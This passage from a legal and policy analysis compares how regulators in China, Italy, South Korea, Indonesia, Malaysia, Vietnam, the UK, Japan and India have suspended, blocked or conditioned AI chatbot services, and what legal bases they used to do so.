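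A regulator would presumably choose the second interpretation. That is reasonable for a short suspension while a provider repairs a filter, but it becomes less convincing as the months pass, because a suspension with no end date harms the provider as much as a punishment would. The same doubt applies to stop orders under the 2026 rules on human-like AI. The maximum fines in those rules, 100,000 and 200,000 yuan, match the ceilings that the State Council set for departmental rules in 2021. The drafters clearly had those limits in mind when they set the fines, but they were less cautious with the power to stop a service.

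### Reconsideration and the courts

A provider can ask for administrative reconsideration, an internal review, within 60 days of learning of a decision. The reviewing body normally has 60 days to decide and can take 30 more. The provincial government would normally review a decision made by a provincial branch of the CAC, while the national CAC reviews its own decisions. The provider can also go to court, either directly within six months or within 15 days of an unsuccessful reconsideration.

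Chinese courts can annul a decision that lacks evidence, misapplies the law, violates procedure or exceeds the authority's powers. They can also change a penalty that is clearly improper, whereas the EU courts could only annul an order to withdraw a model. Neither reconsideration nor a lawsuit automatically suspends the decision. A court can suspend it if enforcing it would cause damage that is hard to repair and suspending it would not harm the public interest. First-instance cases can take six months, and a chatbot could be offline for that time if the decision is not suspended.

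The courts are poorly placed to settle the doubt about Article 21. A company can ask them to examine lower-ranking policy documents alongside its case, but not a formal departmental rule. A court may decline to apply a rule that conflicts with a statute, but doing so can be risky for the judge. In 2003, Li Huijuan, a judge in Luoyang, wrote in a judgment that part of a provincial seed regulation was invalid because it conflicted with national law. The provincial legislature protested, and her court moved to dismiss her. Although her case did not involve a departmental rule, few judges would want to take a similar risk by refusing to apply a CAC rule.

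Scholars doubt that these rights protect companies much in practice. Jamie Horsley, a Chinese law specialist at Yale, argued in a 2022 article on the CAC that the usual legal checks on it are weaker because it is both a state agency and the office of a Communist Party commission. Companies cannot sue Party bodies under administrative law. In *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism* (2021), the legal scholar Angela Zhang described how companies under antitrust investigation tend to cooperate rather than go to court, partly because the agencies have so much discretion over them. AI providers have at least as much reason to avoid a dispute, because they need the CAC's cooperation each time they file a new service.

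Regulators can also apply pressure without making a decision that a company could easily challenge. Under Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law, they can summon a company's legal representative or head for an interview if its network poses a relatively large security risk or has had a security incident. The company must then correct the problems as the regulators require. If it takes its own chatbot offline after the interview, regulators have not imposed a penalty, so the company has no right to a hearing.

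## How China takes AI services offline in practice

Chinese regulators acted against thousands of AI products in 2026 but named very few of them. Most of these actions were part of a four-month campaign that the CAC launched on 30 April. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) lists the first phase's targets, including unfiled models, inadequate security review, unsafe training data and poor labelling of AI-generated content. The second phase mainly targeted content made with AI, such as fake news, violent or vulgar videos and impersonations of real people.

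### What the campaign figures count

The CAC published results for each phase, which the state news agency carried as Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) and Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

| | First phase, reported 6 July | Second phase, reported 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| Products | More than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products | More than 2,400 websites, apps and the like |
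| Items of content removed | More than 6 million | More than 5.61 million |
| Accounts | More than 26,000 | More than 49,000 |
| Other | More than 1,300 AI goods on sale and nine open-source datasets | None given |

The figure of 14,000 probably overstates the number of removals. *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026), an official German-language account, states that the products were removed from the internet. But the Chinese original uses *chuzhi*, "dealt with", which could also cover a warning or an order to correct a fault. The same sentence uses *xiajia*, "taken down", for the goods and datasets. If the CAC had removed all 14,000 products, it could have used that word for them too.

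The total also includes agents, many of which are characters or assistants that users create inside a larger app. On 26 June, Shanghai's internet regulator announced that more than 14,000 agents had been removed from platforms there (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*). If the CAC counted those agents, they would make up nearly all of its national figure. The CAC has not explained how the two counts relate, so the total does not show how many companies lost a whole product.

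The CAC does not mention agents in its September figure, so the apparent sharp fall may not be real. The CAC describes its September totals as cumulative. They must cover only the second phase, because the 5.61 million items of content are fewer than the first phase's 6 million.

Neither report breaks the products down by reason, though some of the 14,000 presumably lacked the required filing or had weak security review, because the first phase targeted both. A missing filing doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong with the model. In practice, a model's developer files it with the regulator, and a company that builds an app on a filed model registers the app separately. Regulators can therefore take down an unregistered app while the model stays in lawful use elsewhere.

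All these figures come from the CAC, and outsiders cannot check them because it has not published a list of the products. Its September report gives examples but replaces most of each name with asterisks.

### Doubao and Qwen close their personalised agents

Companies made the most visible closures of the year themselves, without a published order. On 15 July, the day China's rules on human-like AI took effect, ByteDance shut the feature of its Doubao chatbot that let users create their own characters. Alibaba disabled human-like and user-made agents in its Qwen chatbot on 10 July and its wider agent services on 15 July, The Next Web reported. Tencent had closed the equivalent feature in its Yuanbao chatbot on 30 June, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

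Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May and Qwen had 167 million, but the companies that run them have not disclosed how many of those users had a companion. The last count of agents is from 2024, when Doubao's 26 million monthly users had made more than 8 million.

Users had about ten days' notice. Doubao let them view and export their conversations until 15 October, when it was due to delete the data permanently. Qwen's users lost their earlier conversations at the shutdown. *‘I still miss him’* (Fu, 2026) includes an interview with a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her virtual boyfriend over two years.

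Fu's article describes companies closing services to comply with new restrictions, although its headline attributes the deletion of the companions to Beijing. Doubao gave users a different reason, "product adjustment". Nobody seems to have reported a formal order to close either feature.

The timing strongly suggests that regulation was the reason. Three competitors closed similar features within about two weeks, just before a shared deadline, although Doubao's had been running since at least 2024. The new rules would also have made the feature expensive to keep. Providers must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, build a restricted mode for minors, get parental consent for users under 14, and intervene if a user seems suicidal.

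However, the rules did not require the companies to close the feature for everyone. They forbid virtual partners only for minors (The Star, *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken*, 2026). Smaller companion apps stayed open, as did ByteDance's own companion app, Maoxiang, and ByteDance directed Doubao's users to it.

Commercial reasons help explain why the companies running the large chatbots closed the feature instead of adapting it. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, said that companion agents carried high risk and brought in little money. The industry commentator Liu Dingding told Ma and Zhang that the companies wanted both to comply and to spend less on a feature with limited commercial prospects. ByteDance had recently begun charging for Doubao's coding and productivity tools, which gave it a more profitable use for its computing power.

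The features probably closed when they did because of regulation, and closed altogether because of cost. ByteDance could also keep the strictest duties away from its main chatbot by moving companions to a separate app. That may have moved some of the risk to users without reducing it. In July, Maoxiang's privacy policy still stated only that the app "may" verify a user's age, and a child could register with an adult's phone number.

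The closures did not affect the underlying models, and Doubao and Qwen continued as general assistants.

### Police action against relay platforms

Anthropic and OpenAI do not officially serve users in mainland China, as The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) notes, but many people there reach Claude and GPT models through relay platforms. Relay operators collect foreign accounts, often by registering them in bulk or buying them, and connect them to a server abroad. The server forwards requests from customers in China to the model and returns the answers. Operators told China Newsweek, in *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), that a platform cost as little as 2,000 yuan (about $300) to start and that some platforms charged less than a tenth of the official price.

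In May, a Shanghai operator known online as Guapi announced that he was closing his platform. He wrote that police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models, and that he was out on bail and expected a conviction. China Newsweek reports that other operators then closed in a hurry. One operator, Tang Ke, said that his supplier had begun refusing resellers without an internet business licence, and that he was preparing a new platform with officially authorised models.

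On 8 June, the Ministry of State Security warned the public about relay platforms. According to CCTV News' *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记* (2026), the ministry objected to unlicensed operators, stolen or resold user data, cheap models sold as expensive ones, and data sent abroad without the required security assessment. It also said that some platforms hid malicious code in their services. The ministry did not argue that Claude or GPT models were themselves too dangerous for people in China to use.

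Operators also seem to face criminal risk from how they get access. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, told China Newsweek that getting around a foreign company's login controls could count as breaking into a computer system under Chinese law. On that view, a reseller could face prosecution even if its service never produced an illegal answer. One operator claimed that sharing one paid account among several customers was legal, but no court appears to have tested that claim.

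It is hard to tell how many platforms closed because of the police. TMTPost's *AI中转站的生死一梦*, an article by an outside contributor, cites a rough estimate from people in the trade that 60–70% of the relay platforms that could be found online vanished in the three months after May. The article describes three causes: the police and the CAC shut some platforms, frightened operators abandoned others, and foreign AI companies blocked the accounts that the rest relied on. But many small platforms last only one to three months anyway. When a security team rechecked a sample of them after six months, more than 70% of the addresses no longer worked. Much of the summer's decline could therefore be ordinary turnover.

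The trade survived. In late September, *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reported that relay servers were still helping people in China get around American AI companies' regional bans. The headline gives 80,000 servers and the article's summary more than 10,800, but even the lower number suggests a large market. *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, published by The Information, cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other models.

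Chinese authorities had already tried to stop such resale. In the first half of 2024, the CAC and local authorities punished several website operators for offering access to ChatGPT, according to Feng in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT*. One was a small studio in Chongqing with more than ten websites. The CAC's local branch summoned it for offering ChatGPT without a security assessment, Tech Edition reported. That case was based on the AI rules, while the police case in Shanghai concerned how the operator had obtained access.

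### Which tools regulators used

The 2026 record contains examples of most of the tools that Chinese law provides, from a summons to closure.

| Tool | Example from 2026 | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Summons | Shanghai's regulator summoned six platforms in August | The company's managers |
| Order or instruction to correct | Guangdong's regulator pressed several apps to fix specific violations | The service, and sometimes the model |
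| Removal from app stores or platforms | Beijing's regulator took down a batch of apps | New downloads of an app, or a single agent |
| Suspension | No named case in the CAC's two campaign reports | The service or one of its features |
| Closure | Police and the CAC shut relay platforms | The service |

The six platforms summoned in Shanghai had failed to protect minors from harmful content, according to MLex's *Shanghai summons six platforms in national online child-protection crackdown* (2026). The regulator had inspected a wider group that included AI, gaming, shopping and social media platforms.

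During the campaign, Huawei added a check to its app store for whether generative AI apps had completed their filing and labelled their output.

Only correction can change the model itself, and it does not always do so. In Zhejiang, regulators had companies improve how their systems judge the meaning of a text, make their training data safer and test repeatedly for old faults. A company could do some of this by retraining the model, but it could also leave the model unchanged and improve the filter around it.

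The nine datasets that authorities took down are a different case because developers use such data to train models. The takedowns may make it harder to train new models on them, but they do not change models already trained on the data or delete copies that people have downloaded.

The CAC's September report shows how regulators can use these tools in sequence. Regulators found sexual content and other material harmful to minors in agents on four platforms. For platforms that refused to correct the problem, the report lists warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure. It does not state which platform received which penalty.

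### No known suspension for dangerous capabilities

No Chinese regulator appears to have suspended a leading model because of a dangerous ability, such as planning cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The campaign reports describe failures in filing, filtering, data and labelling, as well as harmful content. The term "security review" mostly refers to checks of a platform's ability to screen material, not to tests of what its model could do without a filter.

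Six of the seven groups of examples in the September report concern social media accounts, and the seventh concerns the agents with sexual content. The July report comes closest to discussing dangerous capabilities when it mentions that the developer MiniMax had blocked attempts to use AI to write viruses and phishing software. The CAC presents this as good practice by the company, not as a reason to restrict its model.

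This evidence is strong for models that are already popular, because hundreds of millions of people use Doubao and Qwen and would notice if either went offline for long. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) lists both, along with Tencent's Yuanbao and Baidu's Ernie Bot, among the services that had tightened their checks on training data and output. Regulators seem to prefer making large providers change their products over taking those products offline.

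The evidence is much weaker for obscure products, because the CAC does not give a reason for each of the 14,000 cases. It could have acted against a small service partly because of what its model could do. It seems unlikely that this happened often, since officials running a publicity campaign would have had good reason to mention it.

The largest gap in the public record is before launch. If the CAC delayed a filing because it was worried about a new model's abilities, or privately persuaded the developer to weaken or withhold the model, there would be no suspension to report and perhaps no public trace. The public record can therefore support a fairly confident answer about suspensions of leading services, but not about models that Chinese regulators may have kept from launching.

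## Privacy, content and newer AI laws used to block AI services elsewhere

Outside China, regulators that have stopped a well-known chatbot have mostly used privacy or content laws that predate it. Italy acted against ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025 under data-protection law. South Korea's privacy regulator got DeepSeek to halt downloads, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 over sexual images. South Korea and Vietnam now also have AI laws that let them order a company to stop, but neither appears to have used this power against a leading chatbot.

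### Italy and ChatGPT

Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets a national data-protection authority temporarily or permanently limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. The GDPR does not mention chatbots, but a hosted chatbot processes personal data whenever someone logs in or types a question. If a company may not process the data of people in Italy, it cannot lawfully offer them the chatbot.

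Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power against ChatGPT after a data leak. On 20 March 2023, a bug showed users the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a later decision in the same case, reports that OpenAI confirmed the bug might also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. The Garante's president signed the order alone on 30 March under an internal rule for urgent cases, and the other members ratified it on 8 April.

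The leak prompted the case, but the order had wider grounds. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) explains that the Garante found OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no proper legal basis for training on it. The Garante also found that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check whether users were at least 13. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply. The Garante sent its first request for information on 4 April, five days after the order.

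OpenAI itself then blocked ChatGPT in Italy. On 3 April it offered to meet the Garante, and its managers spoke to the authority by video two days later. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, and the Garante said it would suspend the order once OpenAI had met the first seven, due by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a notice about its use of personal data for training, let people object to that use, and ask users in Italy their age. It also had to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data.

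OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the seven conditions. ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) announced the chatbot's return the same day, 29 days after the order. However, OpenAI had not fully solved the problem of false statements about people. The Garante wanted people to be able to correct such statements about themselves, or have their data erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI replied that it was still researching correction and offered a form and an email address for requests.

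None of the conditions required OpenAI to test or retrain GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the models behind the free and paid versions. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the block with concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used. These changes improved what OpenAI told users and the choices it gave them, but they did not alter the models' abilities.

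### What the Court of Rome changed

The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, partly over the information campaign required by the ninth condition. In March 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma (2026)). Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its EU base. The court held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland, because Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine.

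The ruling does not cover the 2023 block, which the Garante imposed before OpenAI had a recognised EU base. But it makes a long national block harder to impose on any provider that has one. The court named urgent measures under Article 66 of the GDPR as an exception to the one-stop-shop rule, but these can last at most three months and apply only in the authority's own country. Three months would have been long enough in the ChatGPT case. But if a provider refused to cooperate, the national authority would need the Irish authority or the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, to take over.

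*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, criticises the ruling, arguing that Ireland may have no power over breaches that ended before the Irish subsidiary existed, in which case no authority could punish them. The argument is convincing for fines but matters less for restriction powers, because a regulator normally blocks a service over something the provider is still doing, and the lead authority could act against that.

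### Italy's ban on DeepSeek

The Garante moved faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. On 28 January 2025, it asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China, and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied the next day that they did not operate in Italy, had removed their app from Italian app stores and were not subject to the GDPR. The Garante's press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the reply as completely insufficient. The Garante banned the companies from processing the data of people in Italy on 30 January, 18 days before the deadline.

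The companies claimed that they were not in Italy. The app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked for registered users, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). The Garante found that the privacy policy was incomplete and available only in English, that the companies stored data in China without the required safeguards, and that they had not appointed a representative in the EU. It also treated their unhelpful answer as a breach of the duty to cooperate. Disobeying the ban can lead to criminal penalties as well as fines. The companies had 60 days to challenge it in court.

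Both Italian orders rest on Article 58(2)(f), but the Garante called the one against ChatGPT temporary and the one against DeepSeek definitive, even though it had only just opened its DeepSeek investigation. It also gave DeepSeek no list of conditions for returning. DeepSeek added European terms to its privacy policy in February and appointed an EU representative in May, after the Greek authority ordered it to. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the Italian ban was nonetheless still in force a year after the order, and the Cross-Border Data Forum described it as continuing in March 2026.

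The ban's practical effect is less clear. The order is addressed to companies in Hangzhou and Beijing and does not instruct Italian internet providers to block the website. It also covers only data processed as part of the DeepSeek service. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so an Italian company can run a DeepSeek model on its own servers without breaching the order.

Berlin's data-protection authority had even less success. In May 2025, it asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German app stores or make its data handling comply with the GDPR. DeepSeek did neither, so the authority reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. Christakis and Raj note that the reports were not binding and that both companies kept the apps in their German stores.

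### South Korea and DeepSeek

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) got DeepSeek to pause its chatbot service without issuing an order. The PIPC sent the company questions on 31 January 2025, about two weeks after the chatbot entered the Korean market. Its analysis then found faults in the privacy policy and in how the app passed data to other companies. Because these would take time to fix, the PIPC recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service first, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025). DeepSeek agreed, and its apps disappeared from the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's stores on the evening of 15 February (Associated Press, *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*, 2025).

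The suspension stopped only new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the website, though the PIPC advised users not to enter personal information. In product-law terms, this resembled a withdrawal without a recall, even though DeepSeek ran the model on its own servers and could have cut off everyone in Korea.

The PIPC reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent data, including the text of users' prompts, to companies in China and the United States without consent. One recipient was Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek did not block new transfers of prompts until 10 April. It had also not checked users' ages, although it claimed not to collect data from children under 14. The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano Engine, appoint a representative in Korea and improve its security.

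If a company accepts such recommendations within ten days, Korean law treats them as a formal corrective order, and the company has to report on how it carried them out (Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025)). Christakis and Raj cite Article 63-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act for this rule. DeepSeek published a revised policy in Korean and resumed downloads on 28 April, 72 days after the suspension.

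Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, but The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that it accepted them only partially. Any recommendation DeepSeek rejected would presumably not bind it without a further decision.

Christakis and Raj attribute DeepSeek's greater cooperation in Korea partly to the PIPC's record of tough enforcement. The PIPC also told DeepSeek what to fix, whereas the Garante listed breaches in its order but did not explain how DeepSeek could resume service. With only two cases, it is hard to tell which factor mattered more.

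### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

Content law can work even faster. Around the turn of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI and built into the social network X, began asking it to undress women in photographs. Some of the images showed minors.

Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced on 7 January that it was looking into the images. It blocked Grok on 10 January, relying on Article 9 of Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, which requires private online services to make sure their systems do not contain or help spread prohibited content. The regulation covers websites and apps in general, regardless of how they produce their content.

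Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards. The companies replied that they relied mainly on users reporting bad images, which the regulator considered inadequate because reporting does nothing to prevent them. The MCMC restricted access to Grok on 11 January. The offence at issue was under section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which prohibits sending obscene or grossly offensive content over a network. Section 263 of the Act requires licensed network operators to help the MCMC prevent offences, and is the usual basis for blocking websites in Malaysia.

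Both governments could enforce the block through local internet providers, without xAI's cooperation. The blocks did not stop all access, however. X stayed online, and Grok's account there kept answering users in Malaysia. People could also reach the separate Grok site through a virtual private network, which makes traffic appear to come from another country.

X limited image generation on its platform to paying subscribers on 9 January. Several days later, it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs to put real people in revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after X added safeguards. Indonesia did so on 1 February, after X described its measures in a letter, but kept the option of blocking Grok again.

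Not every regulator that objected to such images blocked the tools used to make them. Garante (2026) describes a formal warning about deepfakes addressed to users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff rather than to the providers.

| Case | Legal basis | From first concern to stop | What stopped | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | 10 days from the leak | The whole service in Italy | After 29 days |
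| DeepSeek, Italy | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | 2 days from the first questions | Lawful processing of data from people in Italy; the app had already gone | Ban still in force in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Recommendation under the Personal Information Protection Act | 15 days from the first questions | New app downloads | After 72 days |
| Grok, Indonesia | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, Article 9 | 3 days from the ministry's first statement | Access through local networks | After 22 days, with conditions |
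| Grok, Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, section 233 | 8 days from the first notice | Access through local networks | After 12 days |

### Dangerous models that break no privacy or content rule

The Grok cases came closest to restricting a model for what it could do, because regulators objected to images it produced and X changed what Grok would produce. But the images were themselves unlawful, and victims could cite them as evidence. A model's ability to plan an attack on a hospital's network may leave no such evidence until someone uses it. If the provider has a sound privacy policy, a legal basis for its training data and a working age check, a privacy regulator has no obvious breach to act on. Content laws may cover instructions for a crime once a chatbot has given them to someone, but they are poorly suited to dealing with weak protection against theft of a model's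 weights or a model that escapes during an internal test.

A determined authority could find a data-protection ground against almost any frontier model, because developers train these models on vast amounts of web text, much of it about identifiable people, and the legal basis for doing so is open to dispute. An authority can also try to stop the training itself. In August 2024, Ireland's data-protection authority went to court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

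South Korea has ordered a company to destroy a model. In January 2025, its privacy regulator, the PIPC, found that the payment company Kakao Pay had sent data on 40 million users to Alipay without their consent, and that Alipay had used it to build a model that scored customers. According to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, the PIPC fined the companies involved and ordered the model destroyed. The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 also accepts that an authority could order a company to erase a model it had trained unlawfully. No authority is known to have ordered the destruction of a leading general-purpose model.

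Using privacy law against a dangerous model would still have a serious drawback, because the remedy has to address the breach and the provider can get the order lifted by fixing its privacy practices. OpenAI was back in Italy within a month with the same models. If the Garante had really been worried that GPT-4 could help someone make a weapon, it would have had no grounds in data-protection law to keep the model offline after that.

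### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act's enforcement decree sets the threshold for these duties at 10^26 operations of training computation, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities.

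To qualify, a system that meets the computation threshold must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of wide and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the Act took effect, the ministry believed no existing model met all the conditions. Developers have trained larger models since then, but they rarely publish how much computation they used, so outsiders cannot easily tell which models qualify.

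If the ministry learns of a possible breach, Article 40 lets it demand documents and inspect the company. If it confirms the breach, it can order the company to take the measures needed to stop or correct it. Article 40 does not mention withdrawing or recalling a model. If a developer has not assessed its system's risks, correcting the breach most naturally means carrying out the assessment. The ministry could argue that the developer must also suspend the system until then, but a court might want clearer wording for such a drastic step. The argument would be stronger if the developer had found a grave risk and released the system without reducing it, because supplying the system would then be part of the breach.

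South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, still has much more leverage over a foreign chatbot than the AI ministry does. A company that ignores an Article 40 order faces a fine of at most 30 million won, about $20,000. The PIPC's fines in the Kakao Pay case came to 8.3 billion won, more than 270 times as much. The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the earliest date for one is January 2027. During that time, it plans to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights. It can still issue orders, but for now a company that disobeyed one would risk little more than its reputation.

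### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, which took effect on 1 March 2026, explicitly provides for suspension and recall. It sorts AI systems into three risk levels and has separate rules for serious incidents, which include harm to life, health, property or cybersecurity. When one happens, the developer and provider must act urgently to fix, suspend or withdraw the system, and must notify the authorities. The authorities can require suspension, recall or a new assessment when they consider it necessary.

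This is much closer to a power based on danger, because the authorities do not need to find a privacy breach or an illegal image. A cyberattack by an AI system would plainly qualify as an incident. However, the power applies to systems rather than models, so it is unclear whether an order against one chatbot would affect other products that run on the same model. The incident rules also work best after something has gone wrong, and are less useful against a dangerous ability that researchers have found but nobody has misused.

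The transitional rules partly fill that gap. Systems already in operation when the law took effect have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education and finance. But the authorities can order the operation of such a system suspended or ended before then if they find that it risks causing serious damage. In the EU, by contrast, it is disputed whether the Commission could remove an older model whose provider does not yet have to comply.

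### Japan and the United Kingdom

Neither Japan nor the UK appeared to have a power to restrict AI models specifically in late 2026. Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, lets the government investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance and advice. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the Act contains no penalties and no power to order a model or service off the market. When Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, Japan's government asked X to improve its safeguards. The government could use other laws against a particular service, including the privacy law under which the regulator warned OpenAI about sensitive data in June 2023.

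The UK has no general AI statute. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and cannot order a company to withhold a model. The government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by early 2026.

In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom can ask a court under the Online Safety Act 2023 to make internet providers block a service that breaks the rules on illegal content. Ofcom opened an investigation into X over the Grok images on 12 January 2026. The Act mainly covers search engines, pornography sites and services on which users share content with each other, so a chatbot that only answers one person at a time could fall outside it. The government announced in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

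The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, can order a company to stop processing personal data, much as the Garante can. In October 2023, it warned Snap that it might have to stop offering My AI, the chatbot in its Snapchat app, because the company seemed not to have assessed the privacy risks properly. Snap revised its assessment, and the regulator closed the case in 2024 without stopping the chatbot.

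## India's 2024 approval requirement and its withdrawal

In early March 2024, India's IT ministry told companies to get government permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. No statute gave the ministry the power to require this, and it dropped the requirement two weeks later, on 15 March. India has an enforceable power to block online services, but the ministry did not use it here.

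### The Gemini answer and the first advisory

In February 2024, a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had called his policies fascist. *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) recounts that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, called the answer a direct violation of criminal law and of India's rules for online intermediaries. Google said that Gemini might not always be reliable on political topics, and Chandrasekhar answered that being unreliable did not exempt a company from the law. The ministry's advisory, issued a week later, had "unreliable" as one of its key words.

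A general election was due within weeks, and the ministry had already written to platforms about deepfakes in December. Still, politics probably influenced the ministry's choice of target. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) notes that Krutrim, a recently launched Indian chatbot, also gave inaccurate and invented answers but attracted much less attention than Gemini.

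The ministry issued the advisory on 1 March 2024. According to the text quoted in BTG Advaya's *India's IT Ministry Issues 'Advisory' On AI Products* (2024), companies needed the government's "explicit permission" to offer under-tested or unreliable models, software or algorithms on the "Indian Internet". They also had to warn users that the output might be wrong, and the ministry suggested using a pop-up. AI-generated material that could mislead people needed a label or hidden identifier showing where it came from. Companies had 15 days to report to the ministry on what they had done, and IAPP notes that the advisory warned of criminal penalties.

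### Why the intermediary rules could not support a licence

The ministry relied on the IT Rules of 2021, made under the Information Technology Act 2000. The Act uses "intermediary" to mean a company that stores or transmits material for other people, such as a web host or social network. Section 79 protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post, provided they exercise due diligence. Under the IT Rules, due diligence includes making reasonable efforts to stop users from posting unlawful material.

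Due diligence is therefore a condition for legal protection. A company that fails to exercise it may face lawsuits or prosecution over its users' posts, but neither the Act nor the rules require permission to launch a product. Sinha notes that the advisory cited no power to require approval, and that advisories have no statutory force because they only explain existing law. BTG Advaya similarly notes that an advisory is not a notification or direction under the Act.

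Even the threat of losing legal protection was weak against AI developers. The Internet Governance Project notes that the IT Rules do not expressly treat AI models as intermediaries. A committee appointed by the IT ministry later acknowledged in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that the protection does not appear to cover many systems that generate or modify content. Google may therefore never have had it for Gemini's answers.

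The approval requirement would also have faced constitutional difficulty. Indian citizens have a right to carry on a business, which the state can restrict only by law. In *Bijoe Emmanuel* (1986), the Supreme Court held that government circulars without statutory backing could not restrict freedom of speech, and a court could well have applied the same reasoning to the right to carry on a business. Foreign companies cannot rely on these freedoms, but they can challenge state action as arbitrary.

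A legal challenge to the requirement as arbitrary would have had plenty of grounds. Neither the Act nor the rules define "platform", "under-tested" or "unreliable". Every language model makes mistakes, so "unreliable" could cover every model or only those the ministry disliked. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, adds that it was unclear what process companies and the ministry would follow. A company that wanted to comply would not have known what evidence to submit or how long a decision would take.

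### The backlash and the ministers' clarifications

Start-up founders complained that only very large companies could afford the testing and the approval process. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called it a travesty. Other critics compared it to the "licence raj", the system of industrial permits that India largely dismantled in 1991.

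On 4 March, Chandrasekhar wrote on X that the advisory applied only to "significant platforms" and not to start-ups. In a second post that day, he presented permission as insurance, saying that companies that put untested AI on the public internet could protect themselves from liability by asking first. Sinha objected that no law seemed to let the government offer such protection, and asked why start-ups should go without it if it was a benefit.

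The senior IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, narrowed the advisory further on 4 March by saying it was meant only for "significant social media intermediaries", according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). The IT Rules use this term for large services that mainly let users interact with each other, and the government has set the threshold at five million registered users in India. A chatbot that answers one person at a time does not fit that description, so on Vaishnaw's reading the advisory would not have covered Gemini, the product that had prompted it.

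Neither minister amended the document, which was still addressed to all intermediaries and platforms. A small company's lawyer would have had to weigh a post on a minister's personal account against an official text that warned of criminal penalties.

### What the ministry dropped and what it kept

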